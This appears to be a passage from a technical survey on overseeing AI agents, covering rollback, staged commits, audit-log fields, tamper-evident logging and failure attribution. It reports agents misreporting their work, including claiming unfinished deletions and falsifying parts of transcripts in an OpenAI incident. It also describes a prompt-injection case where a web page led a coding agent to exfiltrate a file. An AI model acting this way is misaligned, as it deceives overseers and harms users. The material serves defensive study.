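What a user can recover depends on the tool. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

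Restoring only part of the state can produce a combination that never existed. Suppose an agent repairs a file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. If a rollback restores the faulty file but keeps the note, the agent may submit it as tested. Similarly, *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that if a rollback changes only the files, the programs running in memory no longer match them.

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and rolled each run back to a randomly chosen snapshot. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, the snapshot omitted relevant state, and that state was in a different version after the rollback. This never happened with E2B, which saves the whole sandbox. The researchers counted state as relevant if it could change the task's outcome, so many of these mismatches may have been harmless in practice.

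Fuller snapshots can be fast. *RippleCP* (2026) measured averages of 4.4 seconds to save a coding agent's workspace and 9.7 seconds to restore it. Each snapshot used about 14 MB of storage and did not include running programs. DeltaBox saves both files and running programs and takes milliseconds.

### Staged execution: hold, inspect, commit

Rollback undoes a change after it has taken effect, while *staged execution* holds the change back until someone or something has checked it. Databases have long done this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the term to an agent's whole task and requires the system to roll back or compensate for invalid effects if the task fails.

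Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a working prototype. For the email agent, it would operate like this:

1. The system opens a transaction for the task and links every tool call to it.
2. Like Sandlock, it keeps file changes apart from the real files, in a *shadow state* that the agent can read.
3. It puts emails and other outside actions in an *outbox*. Each entry records the recipient, the content and the earlier results that the content came from.
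4. Before anything takes effect, it checks all the changes together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's rules.
5. If they pass, it commits them by updating the real files and releasing the outbox. Otherwise it discards both. It keeps a record in either case.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each call separately would miss. For example, an agent might read an account history, summarise it and email the summary to a partner. Each step is routine, but together they disclose the history. Because the outbox entry links the email to the history, the check can recognise the disclosure even if the summary shares no exact wording with the original.

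Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. Cordon caught all 45 before commit. Simplified versions of existing defences caught 14 and detected another five only after the damage. The researchers built the workflows around the types of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result doesn't show how it would handle risks its designers didn't foresee.

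The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon and a person approving every request, it took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. That reduction wouldn't apply to harmless tasks. On samples from two standard benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

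Cordon also recovered well from failed steps. The researchers compared it with Git, a program that tracks versions of files, in 15 trials.

| Method | Median rollback time | Leftover file differences (median) | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore command left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Cleaning removed these but didn't restore changed file permissions.

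Cordon can hold back only the effects that pass through it, so a plugin that contacts a service directly may act before the check. Staging is also awkward when the agent needs a reply to continue. If the agent has to email the partner a question, the system must release that email before the rest of the task is ready to inspect.

### Reversing and compensating

In 2024, researchers proposed letting people review an agent's actions afterwards, with an undo function for actions the system can reverse and limits on the damage from the rest. Undo can mean a rollback, which restores an earlier state, or a *compensating action*, which is a new action that offsets an old one, such as a refund after a payment. Database researchers described compensation in 1987 for long transactions, which they called *sagas*.

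Suppose the support agent refunds the wrong customer. It edits a file that lists pending refunds, inserts a row in the accounts database, emails the customer and pays out $80.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | Stage it in a separate copy | Restore the old version | Copies that people or programs made |
| Insert the row | Stage it in a database transaction | Delete it or add a correcting row | Reports that already used it |
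| Send the email | Hold it in an outbox | No reversal; a correction may help | The customer's knowledge of its contents |
| Make the payment | Hold it for approval | Ask for the money back | Fees, or a customer who refuses |

If the company stages all four actions, a reviewer can notice the wrong name and discard them before any of them takes effect. If it stages only the file, the other three actions will already have affected the accounts and the customer by the time of the review. Restoring the database from a snapshot would remove the row but might also delete entries other people have made since the snapshot. Adding a correcting row is often safer, and it preserves the history for an auditor.

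Undoing an agent's action requires choosing a compensating action and supplying the right details, such as the reference number of the payment to refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving both steps to a language model, which can invent them. A developer can instead define a refund call for each payment tool in advance and have the harness save the reference number when the payment goes through.

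An agent can also crash between making a payment and recording it. If it pays first, it may pay again after a rollback, and if it records the payment first, it may never pay. Wu and colleagues deliberately caused a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. Effects were repeated or missing in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem, though these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen.

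The harness can avoid paying twice by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique number, to the payment request. If the harness repeats the request with the same key, the payment service recognises the duplicate and doesn't pay again. The service has to support this, and the harness has to store the key where a rollback doesn't erase it.

### Agents repairing their own mistakes

A company might prefer to let the agent notice and fix its own errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this with 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone-support, banking and other everyday tasks. They restored the state as it was right after each error and had different models continue from there. They counted a recovery as full only if the model corrected the error and finished the task without damaging anything else. If there was a user, the model also had to tell them about the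 error.

The best of the 12 models, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a repair plan. The averages across all models were 2% and 5%, respectively. Some of the errors had no known fix. But in the two environments where all the models ran, even the best model with a plan fully recovered from only 54% of the errors that Dokme and colleagues had shown were fixable.

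Passing a task's test was poor evidence that the agent had repaired its error. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed left the original error in place, and some of these left a duplicate payment. Most models also rarely mentioned their errors. In the tasks with a simulated user, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error in 74% of runs without a repair plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%. An auditor can't assume that nothing went wrong just because an agent reported no error.

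The researchers also looked for the moment when each error became impossible to fix. In all nine cases where they could identify it exactly, that moment was the mistaken action itself. Only a check before the action could have helped in those cases, which is a strong argument for staging.

### Rollback can destroy evidence

Suppose the company discovers the wrong refund and restores the agent's sandbox to a snapshot from that morning. This doesn't bring back the $80, and it erases the sandbox's record that the agent sent it. Wu and colleagues give an example with a longer-lasting risk. An agent creates a new access key for a cloud service and fails before saving the key's identifier. After a rollback, it creates another key and manages only that one, so the original stays active but untracked.

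The audit log has to be stored outside whatever the rollback restores. *VST* (2026) describes a system in which agents search for investment signals, and which keeps its working state separate from its audit log. When a step fails, the system deletes the working state but keeps the log and marks it as rolled back. It also keeps the failed material out of the agents' active memory so that they don't reuse it.

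The same applies to Monday's note. Deleting it without keeping a copy would protect future emails but would also remove the evidence that explains Thursday's. The company should first save a copy of the memory file where the agent can't read or change it, then remove the note from the memory the agent uses.

The log also has to keep the abandoned attempt separate from the new one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the steps after a rollback, the results differed in 67.7% of runs in a way that could affect the outcome. If the company kept only the second attempt's trace, it might find a correct refund but no explanation for the missing $80.

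## The audit record: what it must contain and why it can be trusted

Rolling back the sandbox does not erase a log stored outside it. But the log is useful only if it contains the details an investigator needs and the investigator can tell whether anyone has changed it.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should produce. A complete verdict identifies an action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on a different condition.

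| Condition | Auditor's question | Evidence in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The email's text and recipient, and the records the query returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The blocked first attempt and the later approval |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The rule in force and the facts it depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the mail tool back to the employee |
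| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a detailed log of every call may still omit approvals. Integrity affects all the rest, because a log that anyone could have edited is weak evidence of the actions it lists.

Nian and colleagues argue informally that these five conditions are sufficient, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They treat privacy as a limit on what a company should collect rather than as a sixth condition.

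### The email example in numbers

Nian and colleagues also define metrics for each condition. Suppose the email agent's run includes five actions that matter to the company's policies, and reconstructing each one requires four fields.

| Action | In the log? | Time | Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query customer records | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| Query the outside service | Yes | Kept | Kept | Missing | Missing |
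| Try to send the first email (blocked) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Get a person's approval for the second email | No | – | – | – | – |
| Send the second email | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

3 / 5 = 60%

*Record fidelity* is the average share of the required fields that the log keeps for each action it contains:

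(3/4 + 2/4 + 4/4) / 3 = 75%

A company needs to measure both coverage and fidelity. If its log listed all five actions but kept only the time and the tool for each, coverage would be 100% and fidelity 50%, and nobody could tell from it what the email said.

*Lifecycle phase coverage* applies the same idea to the stages of a run. The four stages of this run are gathering information, the first attempt, approval and sending. The log contains evidence of the first and last, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. *Gap burden* measures how much is missing, in steps or time. This run is missing two steps, but another run with 50% coverage could be missing a thousand.

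*Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the log contains the whole chain back to whoever started the task. If there are five relevant actions and the log names Ann, the employee who started the task, only in the entry for the final email, attribution completeness is 20%.

These metrics count all actions equally. An agent that made 99 logged queries and one unlogged payment would have a coverage rate of 99%, even if the payment was the only action anyone needed to investigate. Nian and colleagues let each company set its own passing scores and offer no evidence on where to set them.

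### One missing field can make a policy undecidable

Now suppose the company wants to check the run against four rules.

| Rule | Information required | Can an auditor decide? |
|---|---|---|
| A query may cover only one customer | The query's input | Yes |
| Emails may go only to listed partners | The email's recipient | Yes |
| A person must approve each email to a partner | The approval | No |
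| Customer data may not go to the outside service | The input to that service | No |

The *structural policy decidability rate* is the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, in this case 2 of 4. The auditor can't tell whether the approval rule was followed, even though a person did approve the email, because the log has no field for approvals.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields it requires and L the log. If some field in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide the rule, then

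π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof is that deciding the rule requires every field in F, and the log lacks one. Recording more events of the same kind doesn't help. For example, if a log of a million emails has no approval field, the rule is undecidable for every email.

Adding the field would raise the company's rate to 3/4. The field should also have an explicit value for "nobody approved this", because an auditor who finds the field blank can't tell whether nobody gave approval or the harness failed to record it. The same ambiguity affects whole phases of a run, and Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness might mark the start and end of each phase.

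The result covers only rules that a program can check mechanically. Checking a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judging what the email means. The log can at least keep the email's text so that a person can make that judgement.

### What one entry should contain

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. For the email, they might look like this:

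| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed an email to the partner, with this text |
| Policy evaluation | Version 14 of the mail rules required approval |
| Human approval | Ann's manager approved at 14:01, after seeing this prompt |
| Execution | The harness sent this exact request to the mail server |
| Effects | The server accepted the message |
| Context provenance | The order status, account history and outside service's reply that the agent had read |
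| Code provenance | The versions of the agent, mail tool and skills |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that passed on the task, if any, and the authority it gave |

Separate fields for intent and execution let an auditor check whether the call that ran was the one the model proposed. The approval field includes the prompt shown to the manager, because a manager who saw only "Send email?" did not approve the email's text. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signature that ties the manager to that particular email.

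The audit records leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

Named fields also make a log easier to search. In tests on simulated incidents, searching the structured fields for policy checks or delegations returned only relevant results. With a plain text search, about one result in 77 was relevant for policy checks and one in 13 for delegations.

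The Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key to limit who can read the customer data in the log. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. This protection works only while the company controls disclosure, since a court could demand the key from which all the keys in a batch derive.

### Three places to record

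Developers can record an agent's actions in the framework that runs its loop, at a gateway in front of its tools, or in the operating system.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, model replies, retries and tool choices | What other programs do after a command starts them |
| Gateway | Each call's tool, input, result and policy decision | Calls that bypass it, and what happens inside a tool |
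| Operating system | Programs, file access and network connections on that computer | The purpose of an action, and changes on other computers |

In the email case, the framework could record that the outside service's reply was in the prompt when the model wrote its draft. A gateway could record the draft, the blocked attempt and the approval. The operating system would record a connection to the mail server, but probably not its purpose.

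Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a framework's log lacks system-level detail, while a system monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from one writing malware.

AgentSight combines the two kinds of record without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, to record system events. It also captures the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where encryption software has unscrambled them. Three clues then connect a model's reply to the events that followed:

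- **Process lineage:** the program that acted descends from the agent's own process.
- **Timing:** the event happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- **Matching content:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system event.

In one test of AgentSight, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model identified the attack. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% on three coding tasks, each run three times.

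The three clues don't definitively establish causes, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. Two events half a second apart can be unrelated, especially when an agent runs several programs at once. *AgentBouncer* (2026) avoids some of this guesswork because the agent's software notifies it when each tool call starts and ends. It can then assign the system calls and network requests in between to that tool call. But developers have to build these notifications into the agent, while AgentSight works with unmodified agents.

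### Aegis: measurements at a gateway

Aegis, the tool-call checker described earlier, shows the overhead of recording at a gateway. A small library in the agent's program passes each call to the gateway, which searches the arguments for 22 known attack patterns before applying the company's rules. The gateway adds every decision to a signed log.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested it on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls.

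| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 48 of 48 |
| Harmless calls flagged | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| Median delay over 1,000 calls | 8.3 ms |
| Delay for the slowest 1% of calls | At least 23.1 ms |

The false alarms could become a nuisance, because an agent that made 1,000 similar calls a day would trigger about 12. All six observed false alarms came from legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.

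The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which are what Aegis searches for. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar attacks. Aegis also can't stop or record a call that the agent's code makes without going through the library.

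For an auditor, the test mainly shows that a company can record every intercepted call, including blocked ones, with little slowdown. In the email case, Aegis could have preserved the first draft, which the three-entry log omitted.

### Provenance graphs

A *provenance graph* records how events are related, so an investigator does not have to work this out from a log that only lists them in order. The most widely used format is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It connects *entities*, such as files, with the *activities* that used or produced them and the *agents*, human or software, responsible for those activities.

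Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend this standard with AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. A graph of the email might contain these links:

1. A tool execution produced the email.
2. A model call informed that tool execution.
3. The model call used a prompt.
4. The prompt included the order status, the account history and the outside service's reply.
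5. An earlier tool execution produced the service's reply.

An investigator can follow the links back from the email to everything that was in the prompt. If the service's reply turns out to be false, the investigator can also follow the links forward from that reply to every later action that might have relied on it.

Souza and colleagues developed their system for scientific work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent helps control a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings, and a language model chooses the settings for the next layer. Each choice feeds into later ones, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. Researchers can use the graph to trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and data behind the original mistake. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation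 was unfinished.

A link from the service's reply to the prompt proves only that the model received the reply. The email might have been the same without it. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues therefore classify links by where they come from:

- **Instrumented:** the harness recorded the link during the run, such as which tool produced a result.
- **Inferred:** a person or program worked it out later, such as whether the reply changed the email.
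- **Declared:** the agent stated it, such as a source it claims to have used.

The distinction affects how a company should spend its money. Recording every word the model produced would give more detail, but would not establish whether the reply changed the email. Wang and colleagues recommend logging individual steps, investing in the ability to replay a run, and having people carefully assess the evidence.

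The survey also rated 25 benchmark entries, none of which covered the complete provenance chain from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to external changes and recovery. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting points and rated them without an independent second rater, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark. If they didn't, buyers have no standard way to compare how much of an agent's run each provenance system records correctly.

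### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Declared links are the weakest kind, and an agent's report on its own work has the same weakness. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes several cases in which agents reported completing a task while the system's state contradicted them, including one in which an agent said it had deleted an email that was still in the provider's mailbox. An auditor should therefore check the system as well as the agent's message.

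A model's written reasoning has similar limits. Wang and colleagues point out that it is text the model produced, not a recording of the computation behind its answer. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note without mentioning it.

A transcript from the harness is better evidence, provided the agent can't alter it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

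If a second record that the agent can't alter, such as a gateway log, differs from the transcript on which command ran, the investigator at least knows that one of them is wrong.

### Protecting the log from changes

The simplest protection is *append-only* storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or remove them, so an agent cannot alter the record of its past actions. An outsider still has to trust whoever runs the storage, because an administrator may be able to override the restriction.

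A *hash chain* makes changes detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 2 records the email's text and someone later removes the account history from that text. The fingerprint of entry 2 no longer matches the one that went into entry 3, so the chain breaks between those two entries.

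If a chain is the only protection, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete entries from the end and leave a shorter but valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, demonstrates the deletion problem in a short test. Its checks caught forged signatures and altered identities, times and tools, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Anyone who had kept a copy of a fingerprint from the deleted entries could have detected the deletion.

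*Digital signatures* address the first gap. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't rebuild the chain with valid signatures. The agent must not have access to this key, or it could sign false entries. Signatures add little delay. All of ATI's checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, mostly to verify signatures.

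But the company holds the secret key, so in a dispute about the email, the partner may suspect that the company rewrote its log and signed the new version. To rule this out, the company can regularly give a fingerprint of the log to someone outside, such as a timestamping service that both sides trust. This is called *anchoring*.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their log on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite, so the two sides don't have to agree on a trusted service in advance. They group events into batches and build a *Merkle tree* for each batch by combining the fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one remains. Only this final fingerprint goes on the blockchain, linked to the one from the previous batch. To prove that the email's entry belongs to a batch of 100, the company supplies only about seven other fingerprints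 and none of the other entries' contents.

Anchoring in batches of 100 cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The full system added a median of 48 microseconds per event and detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting version in the researchers' tests.

| Protection | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Ordinary users of the log did not change it | An administrator may override the restriction |
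| Hash chain | Nobody changed an entry and left the rest alone | Someone may rebuild the chain or shorten it |
| Signatures | The holder of the key produced the entries | The key holder may rewrite the log |
| Outside anchor | The log has not changed since the anchor | Someone may change entries made since the last anchor |

None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If an attacker takes over the recording computer at 14:00, the anchored entries from the morning remain reliable, but the attacker can then add false entries with valid fingerprints and signatures. More frequent anchoring leaves fewer earlier entries at risk. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signing.

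Few agent systems seem to use these protections. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they compared. Some may have protections their developers didn't describe.

### Finding missing entries

A log can be fully protected from tampering and still be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee that nobody can secretly change the events in their log, but they explicitly do not guarantee that every event reaches it. Numbering the entries would reveal whether someone had removed one from the middle, but it would not reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, because that action was never numbered.

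This also affects the metrics, because an auditor can't calculate the coverage rate from the log alone. The 60% rate in the email example required knowing that there were five actions, when the log contained only three. An auditor needs an independent count of actions, from a source such as the mail server's list of sent messages or the database's list of queries.

*Mandato* (2026), a proposed gateway that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, includes a plan for such a test. The test would restart the gateway and interrupt its decision service while agents are working, then compare the calls that reached the tools with the log entries. The target is a 100% match, and the developers would treat any gap as a defect. They have published the plan but not the results.

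Wijk and colleagues made a similar comparison after the OpenAI incident. They had a separate store of messages the agents had exchanged, so they drew a random sample of 100 and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' messaging activity, and found that most transcripts lacked a small part of the run. The transcripts also did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times.

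### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

For some systems, keeping a log is also a legal duty. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

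The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, an agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that only answers customers' emails probably would not. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could therefore keep logs for years and discover, when a decision is disputed, that they don't show who approved it.

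## Attribution: from a record to causes and responsibility

Even with a complete and trustworthy log, the company in the email case has to work out which recorded actions led to the disclosure. *Attribution* means establishing which agent, action or principal caused an outcome, and to what degree.

### Asking a model to read the trace

The simplest method is to show the trace to a language model and ask which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* on Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents work together on questions that require web searches, files or code. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents. It produced the other 58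 logs, the longest of which has 130 steps.

In Who&When, a mistake is *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the failed run and τ′ the run that would have followed if one agent had acted correctly at one step. With Z = 1 for failure and Z = 0 for success, the mistake at that step is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. They spent 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels until they had discussed them.

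Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. The table shows averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| How GPT-4o read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step, until it found a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| By repeatedly choosing one half of the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
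| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

One method was best at finding the agent, and another was best at finding the step. When given the whole log, GPT-4o did worse than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the correct step.

The researchers also combined two of the methods on the Magentic-One logs. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through that agent's steps one by one. It found the right agent in 57.0% of cases, as often as when it only read the whole log at once, and the right step in 12.3%, more often than with any single method. But it processed almost nine times as much text as with the whole-log method alone.

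The three basic methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake. An engineer could use that result to decide what to improve, but it would not help the company explain one email.

### Better models and trained attributors

Scores have risen since then. In August 2026, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reported the following results with Claude Opus 5, which did not have the correct answers:

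| Part of Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Systems an algorithm assembled | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In this method, one agent turns the log into a graph that links each action to the earlier work it reused. A second agent starts near the failure and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

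Much of the improvement comes from better models. On the shorter logs, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of cases by reading the log alone, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o. The graph added about nine percentage points. On Magentic-One, an investigator using the best available method would still identify the wrong step in about seven cases out of ten.

Other researchers train models specifically for attribution. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled mistakes. In Bakish and colleagues' comparison, AgenTracer found the right step in 37.3% of the shorter logs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs. *StepFinder* (2026) replaces the language model with a small network that processes the steps as a sequence, and it outperformed language-model judges on both parts of the dataset.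 *ASCon* (2026), which is also a trained model, scored 81.6% for identifying the agent and 63.9% for identifying the step on its main test, which used different data.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can distort the results. If decisive mistakes in a dataset tend to come early, a method that favours early steps, as StepFinder does by design, can score well even without analysing the failure correctly. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone, which gives an investigator no information about the particular run.

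A failure may also have no single right attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which experts can give several defensible attributions for one failure, with their reasons. *POIROT* (2026) includes a benchmark with several faults at once, in a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system. An answer is correct only if it names every faulty agent and no others.

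Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, avoids relying on human judgement for its labels. Its developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution methods now get nearly all the single-agent runs right. But each of these failures has one cause by construction, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods handle failures that need two mistakes. The files can also show where the error was inserted, and *BLADE* (2026) reports removing data that did.

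### Removing an action and replaying the run

A trace can show that the agent read the outside service's reply, but not that the reply changed the email. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about causes needs an experiment. To test whether the outside service's reply led the email agent to disclose the account history, an investigator could do this:

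1. Restore the agent, its files and its tools to their state just before the agent read the reply, with a simulated mail server in place of the real one.
2. Continue the run unchanged, to check that it still produces the disclosure.
3. Restore the same state again and remove the reply.
4. Continue the run and compare the two emails.

If the disclosure disappears, the reply made a difference. This *counterfactual* test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

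Besides removing an item, the investigator can correct an error in the agent's history, insert a new one, or replace a passage with harmless text of the same length, which rules out an effect of length alone. Another test keeps the words and changes their apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which the same false claims appeared either as a model's own earlier thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere.

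The investigator also has to decide whether to change what the agent reads, the state of the world, or both. Suppose a false note led the agent to edit a list of approved partners before it wrote the email. Deleting only the note would leave the edit in place, causing the same mismatch as a partial rollback. To measure the note's whole effect, the investigator has to restart from before the edit. Inherited state can matter a lot. In a coding experiment called ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from a clean copy of the project, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

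Several tools can run such tests, but they differ in how much they rerun. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes from there. CausalFlow replaces one step, then runs the later steps where it can and predicts the others. Causal Agent Replay keeps the actions before a step fixed and repeats the rest many times to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Its developer tested it only on two artificial models with known causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement, for any of the methods they examined, of how closely a restored run matched the original.

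### Why replays drift from the original run

An exact replay needs the same model weights and, because a language model's output is partly random, the same random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a *seed*. The tools must also return the same results, because a changed web page could change every later action. Even if the model always picks its most probable word, small rounding differences can change the output when it runs on different hardware or when a server processes a different number of requests together.

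Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a replay can easily go wrong without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. They then restored five copies of each state with the same seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

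The snapshots had not recorded how many random numbers the original run had used, so each copy restarted the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved and restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original. Checking only the final result would have missed the problem, because the program retried failed calls and always finished with the same score. An investigator should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, step by step, before drawing conclusions from a changed replay.

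A company that uses a model on another company's servers may be unable to control any of this. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable replies matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched.

### What repeated sampling can establish

If exact replay is impossible, an investigator can repeat both versions of the run many times and compare how often the outcome occurs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give a rule for how large the difference has to be. Let q₀ be the share of unchanged replays that end in the disclosure and q₁ the share after the change. The investigator reports a cause only if

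q₀ − q₁ ≥ δ + 2ε, where ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in risk that the investigator cares about, n is the number of replays of each version, and α is the acceptable chance of reporting a cause whose real effect is smaller than δ.

Suppose δ is 10 percentage points and α is 5%. With 100 replays of each version, ε is about 0.148, so the observed difference must be at least 40 points. If the agent disclosed the history in 85 of the unchanged replays and 30 of the replays without the outside service's reply, the difference is 55 points, so the investigator can report the reply as a cause. With 1,000 replays of each version, a difference of 20 points would be enough.

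This rule works poorly for rare failures. If the agent disclosed the history in only 3 of 100 unchanged replays, no change could lower the rate by more than 3 percentage points, so the investigator could not report any cause. Sampling can also establish only that the reply made a disclosure more likely, not that this particular email would have been harmless without it, which is what exact replay tests.

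Du and Chen also recommend reporting how many of the replayed actions match the recorded ones in type, target and details. A poor match may mean that the provider has changed the model since the incident.

### Audita: messages that cite their reasons

Audita combines a protected record with a method for grading causes. Du and Chen designed it for groups of robots that take commands from language models, and they also tested it on software agents. Each message between agents has five parts. For the email, they might look like this:

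| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Author | Support agent |
| Content | Send this draft to the partner |
| Citations | Ann's request, the order status, the outside service's reply |
| Committed effect | The partner's mailbox contains the draft |
| Signature | Made with the support agent's key |

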